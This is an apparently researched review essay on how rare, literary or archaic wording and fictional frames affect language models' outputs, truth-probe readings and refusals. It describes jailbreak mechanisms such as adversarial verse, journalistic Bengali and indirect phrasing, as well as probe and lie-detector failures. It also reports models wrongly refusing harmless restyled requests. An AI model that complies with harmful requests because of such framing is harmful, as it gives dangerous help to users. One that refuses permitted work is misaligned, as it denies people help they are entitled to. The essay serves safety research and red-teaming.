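Abram ran each condition 100 times per model in shuffled order and counted the "dark" guests, such as villains, conquerors and dictators. Claude Haiku 4.5's count hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed more dark guests whenever the prompt contained examples, even lucky numbers. After the extremist codes, a few of its lists consisted of Nazi leaders. In one reply it listed twenty guests, nearly all Nazis or fascists, then identified the numbers as hate symbols and refused to continue. Claude Opus 4.6 shifted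 in the same direction, but only a quarter to a half as much, and never produced a list of Nazi leaders.

Rarity is a poor explanation for this pattern, since 911 and 1984 are almost certainly more common in English text than 853. The lists of Nazi leaders suggest that the meaning of the codes matters, because an ordinary number is unlikely to produce such lists. But neutral numbers also made Sonnet's lists somewhat darker, so part of the effect came from simply having examples in the prompt. Abram measures every condition against a prompt without examples, but a comparison with the neutral numbers would better show how much the meaning of the numbers contributes.

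The science-fiction numbers come closest here to testing genre, but the count of dark guests doesn't measure fictional framing. Captain Picard of *Star Trek* counts as a harmless guest, while Napoleon and Marie Antoinette count as dark. The question also invites fictional guests, so a list full of them would be a valid answer.

Abram suggests that Haiku was unaffected because smaller models lack rich cultural associations. I find this only partly convincing, because Chen and colleagues found leakage in models with just 3 billion parameters. Knowing what 1488 stands for is more specialised than knowing what koalas eat, though. Three models from one company are too few to show how the effect changes with size.

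Common words can also affect accuracy. In *Investigating Linguistic Steering*, Malmqvist (2026) drew 100 adjectives at random from a list of common ones and added them in varying combinations to multiple-choice questions. Malmqvist then estimated each adjective's Shapley value, which is the average change in accuracy when the word joins different combinations of the others. "Zany" lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by about 25 points. "Sarcastic" lowered Llama 3 70B's accuracy by about 7 points near the start of the prompt and about 25 at the end.

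These adjectives were instructions, though. A model that tries to be zany may make a joke instead of choosing an answer, and that would count as an error. So the result is evidence about requested styles, but only weak evidence about words a user happens to mention.

The effects also transferred badly. "Academic" improved the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 and reduced that of GPT-4o-mini. The ranking of adjectives for one model barely predicted the ranking for another developer's model, or even for the same model on a second set of questions. Malmqvist concludes that every model has a few especially powerful words, but for Microsoft's Phi-3 the top ten adjectives accounted for only 13% of the total effect, compared with the 10% expected if all 100 had been equally powerful. For Llama 3 70B the figure was 29%, which supports the claim better. Some of the rankings may be mostly noise, and a striking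 result for one word in one model shouldn't be taken as a fact about the word.

### Is strangeness enough by itself?

A strange word might disturb a model simply because it doesn't belong in the prompt, whatever its frequency or genre. Agrawal and Goyal (2026) provide a useful control in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*. They put random words or sentences before 100 requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors" and ran each request 100 times on four models. As they hoped, the answers became more varied. For plain requests like this one, the median number of different answers rose from 18 to 35 in the small model Gemma 3 4B, but only from 16 to 18 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

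The models still did what the user asked. After "curl clone complication giggle dangerous", one model listed ten indigenous languages. Agrawal and Goyal noticed no irrelevant replies, and ten random words did not have a clearly larger effect than one. However, Agrawal and Goyal required answers in a fixed list format, which left little room for a story, so free-form replies would be a better test.

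They also tried random letters, such as "askfjiwubrc", on Gemma. The published results match those for random words to two decimal places in both sets of questions, which may be a copying error. If the figures are right, the extra variety came from oddity alone, not from the meaning of the words.

Nonsense had a much larger effect in the dinner-party experiment. When the examples contained words like "blarn", Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more nonsense in about 40% of its replies and never got to the guest list. The effect was probably larger because of where the nonsense appeared. Agrawal and Goyal put it before the request, where a model can ignore it. In Abram's prompts it took the place of the assistant's own answers, which gave the model a pattern to follow. The two experiments used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive.

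Rare tokens also appear in strings that computers generate to control a model. The best-known example is the near-gibberish that makes some models comply with harmful requests. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, studied computer searches for strings that produce the same replies as an ordinary prompt. One search replaced a sentence about a boy called Bob and his picture with a jumble that began "Timothy telling None display colours". In the two models whose training data the team could inspect, the strings contained rarer tokens than the ordinary prompts did. Melamed and colleagues suggest that poorly trained tokens give the search a stronger signal.

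The search may turn up rare tokens simply because it can choose from the model's whole vocabulary, and most entries in any vocabulary are rare. Even tokens picked at random would be rarer than those in normal writing, so random strings are the better baseline. The rare tokens may also not be the ones that affect the output most. When the team removed one token at a time, the most influential was often a punctuation mark. In the string about Timothy, removing the final exclamation mark changed the model's output more than five times as much as removing any other token.

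Simple classifiers could also distinguish these strings from ordinary prompts by the model's internal activity, although both led to similar replies. A change in internal activity in response to "eldritch" would therefore not be enough to show that the word had produced a fictional frame.

### The missing experiment

A basic version of the experiment that nobody seems to have run, with rarity and genre varied independently, would need four groups of words:

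| | Suggests a genre | Suggests no particular genre |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | "eldritch", "unhallowed" | "doorkeeper", "sunshade" |
| Common | "ghost", "dragon" | "window", "kitchen" |

The word should appear where it doesn't change the task. A user could write, "I'm saving this in a folder called Eldritch. How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" The experimenter would then repeat the request with a word from each of the other groups as the folder name, and once with no folder name. Chen and colleagues found large effects from a shop that someone merely walked past, so a passing mention might be enough.

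Choosing the words is the hard part of the experiment. The rare words in the two columns should be equally rare, and the common ones equally common. The rare and common genre words should also have similar likelihood ratios, or else the effect of a word's rarity couldn't be separated from the strength of its association with the genre. But the most common words can't have very high ratios, and two words whose ratios match against one comparison text may not match against another.

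Rare words also usually consist of more tokens. White and Arase dealt with a similar problem by checking that their result held for sentences of equal token length, and an experimenter could do the same here. Asking the model to repeat each word first would help exclude glitch tokens.

Each reply would then get three scores. Raters who can't see the folder name would judge whether the model had started a story or taken on a role. Questions with known answers would measure factual accuracy, and requests near the limit of what a model should answer would measure refusal. Researchers have already tested the effect of literary wording on refusal in other ways.

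If rarity causes the shift into fictional framing, both groups of rare words should raise the rate of such framing. If genre causes it, "ghost" and "eldritch" should both raise the rate, while "doorkeeper" should have no effect. Rarity and genre could also interact, so that genre words have a larger effect when they are rare. The likelihood account predicts no such interaction once the ratios match.

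How many prompts would this take? Suppose that fictional framing occurs in 5% of replies with neutral words and 10% with genre words. The experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of prompts in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 432

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The terms in brackets measure the random variation in each group, and 0.05 is the difference to be detected. A slightly more exact formula gives 435.

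Detecting an interaction takes more, because it compares two differences and all four groups add random variation. If the rate is 10% for rare genre words and 5% for the other three groups, the calculation becomes:

n = 7.85 × (3 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 0.05² ≈ 730

That is 730 prompts in each group, or 2,920 in total. Both figures assume that every prompt is independent, which is untrue if many prompts share a word. A thousand replies to "eldritch" would reveal very little about rare words in general. Wu and colleagues handled this by giving each word its own baseline in their statistical model. The experimenter also needs many different words. If ten prompts share each word and their results have a correlation of 0.05, an invented but modest figure, the number of prompts needed grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45. Each group then needs about 1,060 prompts and 106 different words.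 Finding 106 suitable words for the group that includes "eldritch" could take longer than running the prompts.

The true rates may also be much lower in a commercial chatbot. Distinguishing a rate of 0.5% from 1% would take about 4,700 prompts per group, even without testing for the interaction. That experiment would still be small compared with Malmqvist's study of adjectives, which used about 1.4 million queries.

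## Does a fictional frame change what a model treats as true?

Counting a model's false answers in a fictional frame does not show whether the model treats them as true. A model playing a medieval physician may say that bleeding cures a fever while its internal activity still marks the claim as false, in which case it is asserting the claim only in role. But the frame could also make the model process the claim as it processes ordinary facts. The model would then represent the claim as true, in the limited sense that measurements of its internal activity would give the same reading as for a fact.

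The user sees the same reply whether or not the model still represents the claim as false. The investor who received a containment report in the style of the SCP Foundation would have been misled in both cases. But if the model does still represent the claim as false, a monitoring program might detect that, and a sceptical question might make the model withdraw the claim.

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model has changed its beliefs or is only playing a role. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures belief by what a model states and which actions it chooses, so a model that simply stayed in role would count as having changed its beliefs. *Did you lie?* (2026), which evaluates lie detectors, raises the opposite concern that some role-play prompts may make a model sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its answer would not be a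 lie.

### How a truth probe works

A truth probe reads from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a statement as true. To train one, researchers start with statements whose truth is beyond doubt, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia" and "The city of Krasnodar is in South Africa". They run each statement through the model and record its activity at one token in one layer. This gives a list of thousands of numbers, h. They then look for weights, w, and a constant, b, that separate the true statements from the false ones:

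score = w · h + b

A positive score means "true" and a negative score means "false". The researchers can then apply the probe to statements that were not in its training data, or to the same statement in a different context.

A probe learns whatever distinguishes true from false statements in its training examples, which may not be truth itself. True statements are usually also more likely, and in a chat they are usually what the instructions call for. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated these properties by telling Llama 3.3 70B to answer in square brackets. They compared two answers to 7 + 6: "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes they tested tended to score the wrong sum as more truthful, and the exception gave reversed readings on other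 tests.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that context often shifts a probe's output even when the context should have no bearing on whether a statement is true.

Wording can mislead these measurements too. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activity while it played honest and deceptive characters, and used the difference to detect lies. In one test, the lies and the honest replies were the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." On Llama 3.3 70B, the method did no better in that test than directions chosen at random. It had mostly been responding to the words of a denial. Al Zami and colleagues also cite Joshi and colleagues for the point that roles differ in style as well as honesty. A badly designed probe might therefore react to "thee" and "thou" and appear to show a change in belief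 when only the register had changed.

### When true and false answers swapped places

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a probe's readings change during a chat, mainly using Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained the probe on yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and gave the model each question with both possible answers. The probe read the model's activity at the word "Yes" or "No", so it could also score answers the model would never have chosen.

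As a control, Lampinen and colleagues first told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two wrong answers, one of which placed all the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The probe's readings reversed, so false answers now scored as true. A short game is unlikely to have changed what the model represents about sound in space. The probe had probably learned to detect the answer that the situation called for, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day versions of the questions together, so that it had to find a signal that the game did not reverse.

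They summarised its readings with a margin score, which adds up a difference over all the questions:

margin = Σ [score(true answer) − score(false answer)]

Suppose the true answer to a question scores 3 and the false one −2. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means that true and false answers have, on the whole, swapped places. (These scores are invented.)

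Lampinen and colleagues then replayed two conversations as though Gemma had written the assistant's side. One was part of a published conversation about whether the model was conscious. In the other, the assistant described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. In both, the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same.

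The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the share that were correct.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
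| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, the model got every question about chakras wrong but still got 95% of the general ones right. A test of general knowledge alone would have shown very little change. The model also did worse on questions about what it is, which is unsurprising because it had claimed to be a god during the conversation.

The consciousness result is harder to interpret because the "true" answers are open to dispute. Lampinen and colleagues count the model's denials of subjective experience as factual. They included the chakras conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

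Replaying another model's words to Gemma was enough to cause the swap, and a conversation that Gemma wrote itself had a similar effect. In another test, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the readings switched back and forth as the model took each side. A lasting change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with every speaker, so Lampinen and colleagues favour the explanation that the readings follow the role the model is playing.

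Adding a single corrective exchange to the end of the chakras conversation also moved the readings for chakras much of the way back, though true answers still didn't score above false ones. In that exchange, the user said that the model had been undergoing evaluation, and the model criticised its earlier replies. Unexpectedly, the margin between true and false answers to general questions shrank, even though the model still answered them about as accurately.

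Fiction clearly labelled as fiction had a much weaker effect. When the user asked for a story and the model wrote one about a civilisation inside the sun, the readings hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model that shared Gemma's name changed them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness did. Labelling may not be the only reason, because the model narrated the stories but spoke as itself in the conversations. Still, the result suggests that an unannounced frame is more of a concern than a story the user requested.

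The effect may also depend on model size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a similar but weaker swap, and the 4-billion-parameter one changed little. Lampinen and colleagues tested only a few conversations. Their probe also measures the activity after an answer is already in place, so they can't show that this activity causes the model to give false answers.

### Darwin and the luminiferous aether

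*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) appears to reach the opposite result. In the study, Llama 3.3 70B played 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. The simplest method was a system prompt describing the character, the period and the limits of the character's knowledge. With this prompt, the model answered in character 100% of the time when asked for surface details such as name, birthplace and occupation.

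The test for each persona used 120 false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false statements on matched topics that the person would have rejected. If playing Darwin changed what the model represented as true, its representation of the aether statement should have moved towards those of true statements.

It did not, but the persona still left a mark. Prompting lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, including plain truths, and the claims that the persona would have believed fell least. Sturgeon and colleagues call this selective protection:

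protection = change for claims the persona would believe − change for matched claims it would reject

In one layer of the model, prompting lowered the average score of the believed claims by 0.91 and of the rejected claims by 1.88, so the protection was 1.88 − 0.91 = 0.97. In a deeper layer, where the probe works better on chat text, the protection was 0.86. It was positive for all 15 personas. The protected claims still stayed close to the other falsehoods and did not group with the truths, so "protected" means only that their probe scores fell less than those of the rejected claims.

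Some of the protection may have come from the historical period rather than the specific person. Besides using a system prompt, Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model up to 32 questions and answers about a persona's life without naming the person. In one layer, protection was 0.88 with these biographical facts, 0.67 with facts about the other personas' lives, and 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia facts. Most of the effect therefore appeared even when the biographies belonged to the wrong people. One possible reason is that any set of historical lives suggests an older kind of text. But these figures are weak evidence for an effect of genre, because they come from a layer where the probe was no better than chance on chat text, and because only the matching biographies gave positive protection in the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

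### How much deeper does training go?

A prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested three kinds of training that do, which give some idea of what a deeper change would look like.

Persona fine-tuning trains the model on 300 answers written in character. Character training is more thorough and builds a persona from a written description of its voice and worldview. The comparison case was emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Narrow training on archaic bird names also had broad effects.

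To compare these models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the probe's scores so that 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The lift is how far a kind of training moves a set of false claims along this scale. They also tested behaviour by presenting a false claim as the model's own statement and then challenging it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

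| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The shifts in this table are not strictly comparable. The figure for character training is a gap between believed and rejected claims, while the others are direct increases. It also comes from the less reliable layer, and the gap in the deeper layer is 0.201. The emergent misalignment figure was measured on different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities. The ranking is plausible, but the exact differences between the three figures shouldn't be relied on heavily.

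Persona fine-tuning is the most striking case because the model role-played so convincingly, giving its character's identity 98.4% of the time. Yet the outdated claims ended up at 0.43 on the scale, compared with 0.86 for true claims that the character believed. Training added only 0.05, so the outdated claims must have started near 0.38, evidently because they were more plausible than the simple falsehoods that define zero.

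When challenged, the fine-tuned model often withdrew a claim while staying in character. When the claim was a belief of the period that is still considered true, the model defended it 64.9% of the time. It was also more likely to stand by claims with higher probe scores, though the correlation was only 0.21. This is evidence that the probe measures something relevant to the model's behaviour.

The misaligned models' behaviour is less clear evidence of belief. They defended false claims at high rates on every subject, including simple geography, so the test partly measured a general reluctance to back down. However, the larger shift in their probe readings doesn't seem to be due to more training. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained a character model on as many examples as a misaligned one (7,049), the lift on Llama was 0.17 for the character model and 0.44 for the misaligned model.

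Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different measurement and found a similar difference between prompting and training. Their tool translates activity in a model's middle layers into words, and they counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". When the prompt of an ordinary Qwen3-8B contained a false fact, these words appeared much more often than without one. When the model went along with the fact, its answers almost always named the prompt as the source.

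Sutradhar and Roger then trained the model on documents about thousands of false facts, stating the relevant fact in the prompt for each document. Afterwards, a new false fact in the prompt no longer produced the extra words, and the model often treated that fact as its own knowledge. So a prompt can have this effect on a model trained to respond that way, but stating a falsehood in the prompt wasn't enough without the training. Qwen3-8B is a small model, though, and Lampinen and colleagues found weaker changes in smaller models.

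### Do the two studies conflict?

Lampinen's and Sturgeon's groups asked similar questions but set up their experiments very differently.

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Source of the frame | A conversation in which the assistant makes the claims itself | A description of a character, facts about a life, or training |
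| Topics | The model's consciousness, chakras | Outdated beliefs about science and history |
| Probe's training | Yes/no answers, with and without opposite day | Plain true and false statements outside a chat |
| Where the probe reads | The "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn | The end of a statement in the user's turn |
| Effect on the false claims | Swapped places with the true ones | Under prompting, stayed close to other falsehoods |

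The choice of model probably isn't the main reason for the difference. Von Klinski and colleagues tested both models with 15 personas that deny established facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from Harry Potter. They took the model's normal, true answer to a question and the persona's false one, and placed each after the persona's system prompt. They then measured how often a probe ranked a true answer above a false one. A score of 1 means it always did, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it always ranked the false answer higher.

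A new probe scored 0.976 on Llama and 0.900 on Gemma 3 27B, so true and false answers stayed largely distinct in both models during a short role-play. This agrees with Sturgeon and colleagues.

However, the choice of probe can reverse the conclusion. In one earlier method, researchers ask the model "Did you lie?" and read its activity at the reply. On Llama, this method scored 0.901 when each answer followed its original prompt, but 0.328 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. A researcher who used only this method might have concluded that role-play makes the model treat true statements as false and false ones as true.

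The same problem might explain the chakras result. Lampinen and colleagues used opposite-day examples as a sensible precaution, and the new probe by von Klinski and colleagues is similarly trained on some questions with a system prompt that requires a wrong answer. But opposite day is only one way to make a false answer the expected one. After a long conversation about chakras, the expected answers to questions about chakras are false, while the expected answers to physics questions are still true. A probe that partly tracked the expected answer would therefore produce much the same pattern that Lampinen and colleagues found.

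The position of the statement is a less convincing explanation. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the false statements in Sturgeon's tests were in the user's turn, so the model might have treated them as somebody else's opinion. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little with a method that puts the statements in the assistant's turn.

Length can't be the whole explanation either. The argument between two copies of a model reversed the readings from one turn to the next, while 32 exchanges about a historical figure's life did not make outdated science look true. But those exchanges never mentioned the claims being tested, whereas the assistant had already argued for the claims at length in the conversations that Lampinen and colleagues replayed. Topic may also contribute, since questions about machine consciousness have no agreed answers, but this explains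 the chakra results less well.

The most likely explanation is that probe readings change when the assistant has asserted the claims as its own, and change much less when the prompt assigns a character or requests a story. That would fit the weak effect of the story about the sun, which contained many false claims but was clearly fictional. A direct test would have a model play Darwin and argue for the aether over ten turns, then compare the readings of several probes. Von Klinski and colleagues studied only single replies and recommend studying longer conversations in future work.

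In all three models they tested, their probe did worst on a fictional persona. For the wizard on Gemma 3 27B, it scored only 0.693. They suggest that models are trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about those worlds are entangled with facts about the real one. Some of the questions may also be ambiguous. "Is a winged horse a living animal?" has a different answer in Harry Potter's world, but a model might reasonably take it as a question about that world even without a wizard in the prompt.

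### What this means for rare words

None of these role-play experiments varied the rarity of words in the prompt. The chakras conversation probably contained more unusual vocabulary than a chat about physics, but it also contained the claims being tested. The studies are therefore evidence about what happens once a model is in a frame, regardless of what caused it. If "eldritch" led a model to write an obvious horror story, its representation of the facts would probably not change. If the word instead led to a long exchange in which the assistant presented invented secrets as its own knowledge, the model would be more likely to represent claims about those secrets as true. A truth probe might then misclassify those claims, which are the most important ones for a monitor to catch.

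*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing rarity. The researchers asked 21 open models whether real statements were true, false or neither, then repeated the question after a list of 100 other statements. Some lists drew on well-known fiction, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Others used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

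Invented names changed models' truth judgments more than fictional statements did. After reading statements with invented names, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the city statements it had previously judged true, compared with 27% after fictional statements. For word definitions, the share was 49% to 67% with invented words, depending on how Dies and colleagues had constructed them, and 34% with fictional ones. One set of invented words matched the letter patterns of the fictional ones, so spelling is unlikely to explain the difference.

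This is evidence that unfamiliarity can have an effect without a recognisable genre, and it runs against the idea that fiction disturbs a model's judgement of facts the most. But a hundred statements full of made-up names are very different from one rare word in an ordinary request. "Eldritch" is also a real word that appears many times in models' training data, so it may be closer to Bikini Bottom than to Norminsk.

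Dies and colleagues found much smaller changes with probes, affecting less than 8% of the true statements. In that part of the study, they retrained the probes with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true, then checked how the probes classified the real ones. The small change means that relabelling hardly moved the boundary between true and other statements. Because they didn't measure the models' activity after the lists, this result can't show whether a model still represents the facts correctly when it gives wrong answers after reading a hundred sentences about places like Norminsk.

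## Does literary or archaic wording change whether a model refuses?

A model may represent the facts correctly and still help with something it would normally refuse. Refusal is easier to study than belief, because researchers can make the same harmful request in two styles and count how often the model complies. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) found that verse raised the rate of unsafe answers in every model family they tested. The cause is less certain, because verse differs from prose in much more than vocabulary.

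### Verse and attention in Qwen3-14B

Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026), in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, looked for the cause inside the open model Qwen3-14B. They gave it 1,197 harmful requests in prose and 1,200 in verse that asked for the same things. The model gave unsafe answers to 125 of the prose requests (10.44%) and 563 of the verse ones (46.92%). Three other models judged the answers, and people checked the verdicts.

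To test whether the model had failed to recognise the verse as verse, the team recorded its attention over the first 50 tokens of every reply. They reduced each recording to 72 numbers describing how strongly the model attended to six kinds of token in the prompt, at three stages of the reply and in four groups of layers. A simple classifier given these numbers told verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Classifiers predicting whether the answer would be unsafe reached only 67.3% accuracy for prose and 65.8% for verse. Always guessing "safe" would have scored 53% for verse.

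The model processes verse differently from prose, but we can infer little from that difference about whether it will refuse a particular request. The classifier's 98.5% result may partly reflect prompt length, because the verse prompts were 3.3 times as long on average and a model has a fixed amount of attention to share among tokens. Attention to punctuation was also among the classifier's most useful clues, and that is weak evidence that the model had entered a literary frame. The decision to refuse may also depend on parts of the network that the study didn't examine. The study covered one fairly small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

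### A literary frame or missing cues

There are two main explanations for the extra unsafe answers. One is that the model enters a literary frame. It treats the request as a piece of writing to interpret or continue, and the usual rules seem not to apply, much as they didn't for the "DAN" character. (A shift away from the assistant persona could have a similar effect.)

The other possible explanation is that refusal training is tied to explicit wording. If most of the harmful requests in that training are blunt, the model may learn to refuse blunt words more than harmful aims. A literary version of a request often lacks those words, so the model may understand it well enough to answer it without recognising it as one to refuse.

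If the frame causes the unsafe answers, verse that keeps the explicit terms should still get them. If the absence of those terms is the cause, that verse should get refusals, and indirect requests in ordinary prose should get unsafe answers too.

### What the vocabulary tests favour

Sorokoletova and colleagues tested the first prediction on 30 pairs of prose and verse requests. They began by removing poetic devices from the verse and adding them to the prose, mostly one at a time. No single device was decisive, and each change altered the outcome in about 16% of cases on average. Removing rhyme turned 5 of 30 unsafe answers into refusals, and adding it turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers.

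Adding rhyme led to an unsafe answer in seven cases, but the researchers don't think the rhyme itself was the cause, because making the lines rhyme had also replaced words that typically lead to refusal. When they tested vocabulary directly, only moving the explicit harmful terms from the prose into the verse had a consistent effect. More neutral vocabulary changes did not.

This favours the second explanation, but the sample is small. With 5 changes in 30 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%, which is too wide a range to rank one poetic device above another. The researchers conclude that irregular style and the loss of explicit terms work together.

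The second prediction has much more support. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness, without any literary style. Two models and two people checked that the intent stayed the same. Gemma-4-31B answered 52.6% of the indirect versions, 11.0% of the direct ones and 1.9% of the blunt ones. A request counted as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight replies, so these figures aren't comparable with those for Qwen3-14B.

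Karne had the answers graded against the original request to check whether the indirect requests were milder ones that the model was right to answer. The model refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer form. Of these, 297 (86%) received at least one answer that both graders considered harmful.

Karne also measured how harmful each request appeared in the model's internal activity. This reading fell as the wording became softer, and it was lowest for the requests that the model answered. In earlier work that Karne cites, the reading often stayed high for some jailbreaks even though the model complied. Taking the same reading for verse would help to decide between the explanations. A high reading would suggest that something such as a frame had overridden the refusal. A low reading would suggest that the model had missed the harm, but the model might also treat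 a request as less harmful because it appears in a story.

### When the frame matters more

The best evidence for the frame comes from Bengali. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models the same harmful requests in several forms, including plain English, formal newspaper Bengali and casual text-message Bengali.

| Form of the request | Unsafe or partly unsafe answers | Clearly harmful answers |
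|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| Newspaper Bengali | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Casual Bengali | 45.8% | 7.7% |

On matched requests, the gap between newspaper and casual Bengali was 17 points. Part of the general problem is that safety training seems to lack the local words for many crimes. The team searched 80,587 English safety prompts for 20 such terms and found only one, which appeared once. But both Bengali versions use these local terms, so their absence from training can't easily explain the 17-point gap.

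The replies suggest a better explanation, which is that the models treated the request as a journalistic task. One of the researchers read 200 unsafe or partly unsafe replies to the newspaper versions, and 194 (97%) took the form of a news article, with invented bylines and quotations from experts. ChatGPT's reply to Geoff Lewis similarly adopted the format of a containment report.

The newspaper prompts differed from the casual ones in framing as well as register. They were framed as reporting, while the casual ones were framed as a request for help from a friend or in an emergency. The result may have more to do with the implied purpose than with formal words. It doesn't depend on rarity, since educated readers see newspaper Bengali every day.

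In Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's safety tests, reviewers similarly found that failures were concentrated in requests presented as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. The card gives no count, and an open request for role-play is a much clearer signal than a few literary words. Still, missing terms alone can't easily explain such failures. Missing terms probably explain more of the effect of verse, while framing probably explains more of the effect of newspaper Bengali.

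### Do archaic words matter in themselves?

None of these experiments shows that literary or archaic wording changes whether a model refuses. In the vocabulary test on Qwen3-14B, the change that mattered was the presence of explicit harmful terms, and a text can be archaic with or without them. The test didn't compare archaic words with equally indirect modern ones.

*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models and recorded unsafe answers to 3.84% of direct requests, compared with 36.8% to 64.7% for requests in five literary or scholarly styles. The rate was highest for a style that used archaic theological terms. However, every style also gave the model an analytical task, which could have changed its behaviour independently of the vocabulary.

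None of these studies measured how often the words in their prompts occur in ordinary text, so they provide no evidence about rarity. A fair test would need four versions of each request, in plain and in archaic language, each with and without the explicit terms. If only explicit terms matter, models should refuse the two explicit versions about equally often. Another pair in rare but modern words would show whether any effect of the archaic language came from its age or its rarity.

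### Testing a request in several registers

Red-teaming is the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. A red team that tested Qwen3-14B only in prose would have found unsafe answers about 10% of the time, less than a quarter of the rate in verse. Red teams can address this by testing each request in several registers, such as casual, legal, liturgical and literary. This would find weaknesses that affect a whole style, but it wouldn't reliably find a planted trigger, which may depend on one exact string.

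The results should also be reported separately for each register. Suppose that a tenth of the requests in a test are in verse and the rest in prose. With the rates for Qwen3-14B, the overall figure would be:

0.9 × 10.44% + 0.1 × 46.92% ≈ 14.1%

That looks only slightly worse than the result for prose, although the model fails on nearly half of the verse.

Using matched rewordings also allows testers to count how many requests changed outcome. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only those requests:

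χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of requests that got an unsafe answer only in the archaic version, and c is the number that got one only in the plain version. Suppose that b is 20 and c is 5 out of 100 requests. The statistic is 15² / 25 = 9, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. If b were 50 and c were 35, the difference would still be 15 points, but the statistic would be only about 2.6. So many requests would then have changed in both directions that the difference could easily be chance. (These counts are invented.)

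Red teams also need harmless requests in the same registers. Otherwise, a developer could get a perfect score by training the model to refuse everything in verse. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their test has no such requests. They therefore can't tell whether a model that became stricter about newspaper Bengali would start refusing to help real journalists.

### What developers and benchmarks already test

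Among recent system cards, the closest test of whether literary or archaic wording affects refusals is an experiment in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic generated 70,000 harmful and 70,000 harmless requests in English, then restyled them by making the harmful ones less explicit and giving the harmless ones academic framing or elaborate justifications. The table shows how often four models refused harmless requests in the standard test and in the restyled one.

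| Model | Standard test | Restyled requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 8.50% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 6.01% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.04% |

Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat a long justification as an attempt to make a bad request look legitimate. A change of style can therefore cause wrongful refusals as well as unsafe answers, which is why harmless controls matter. The two tests used different requests, though, and the standard one covered seven languages, so style may not explain the whole difference.

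Restyling harmful requests had little effect on Opus 4.6, which gave harmless replies 99.64% of the time in the standard test and 99.18% in the restyled one. This suggests that a model need not depend on explicit wording as heavily as Gemma did in Karne's results, although the requests and scoring were different. Anthropic didn't test verse or archaic language, and didn't break the results down by style.

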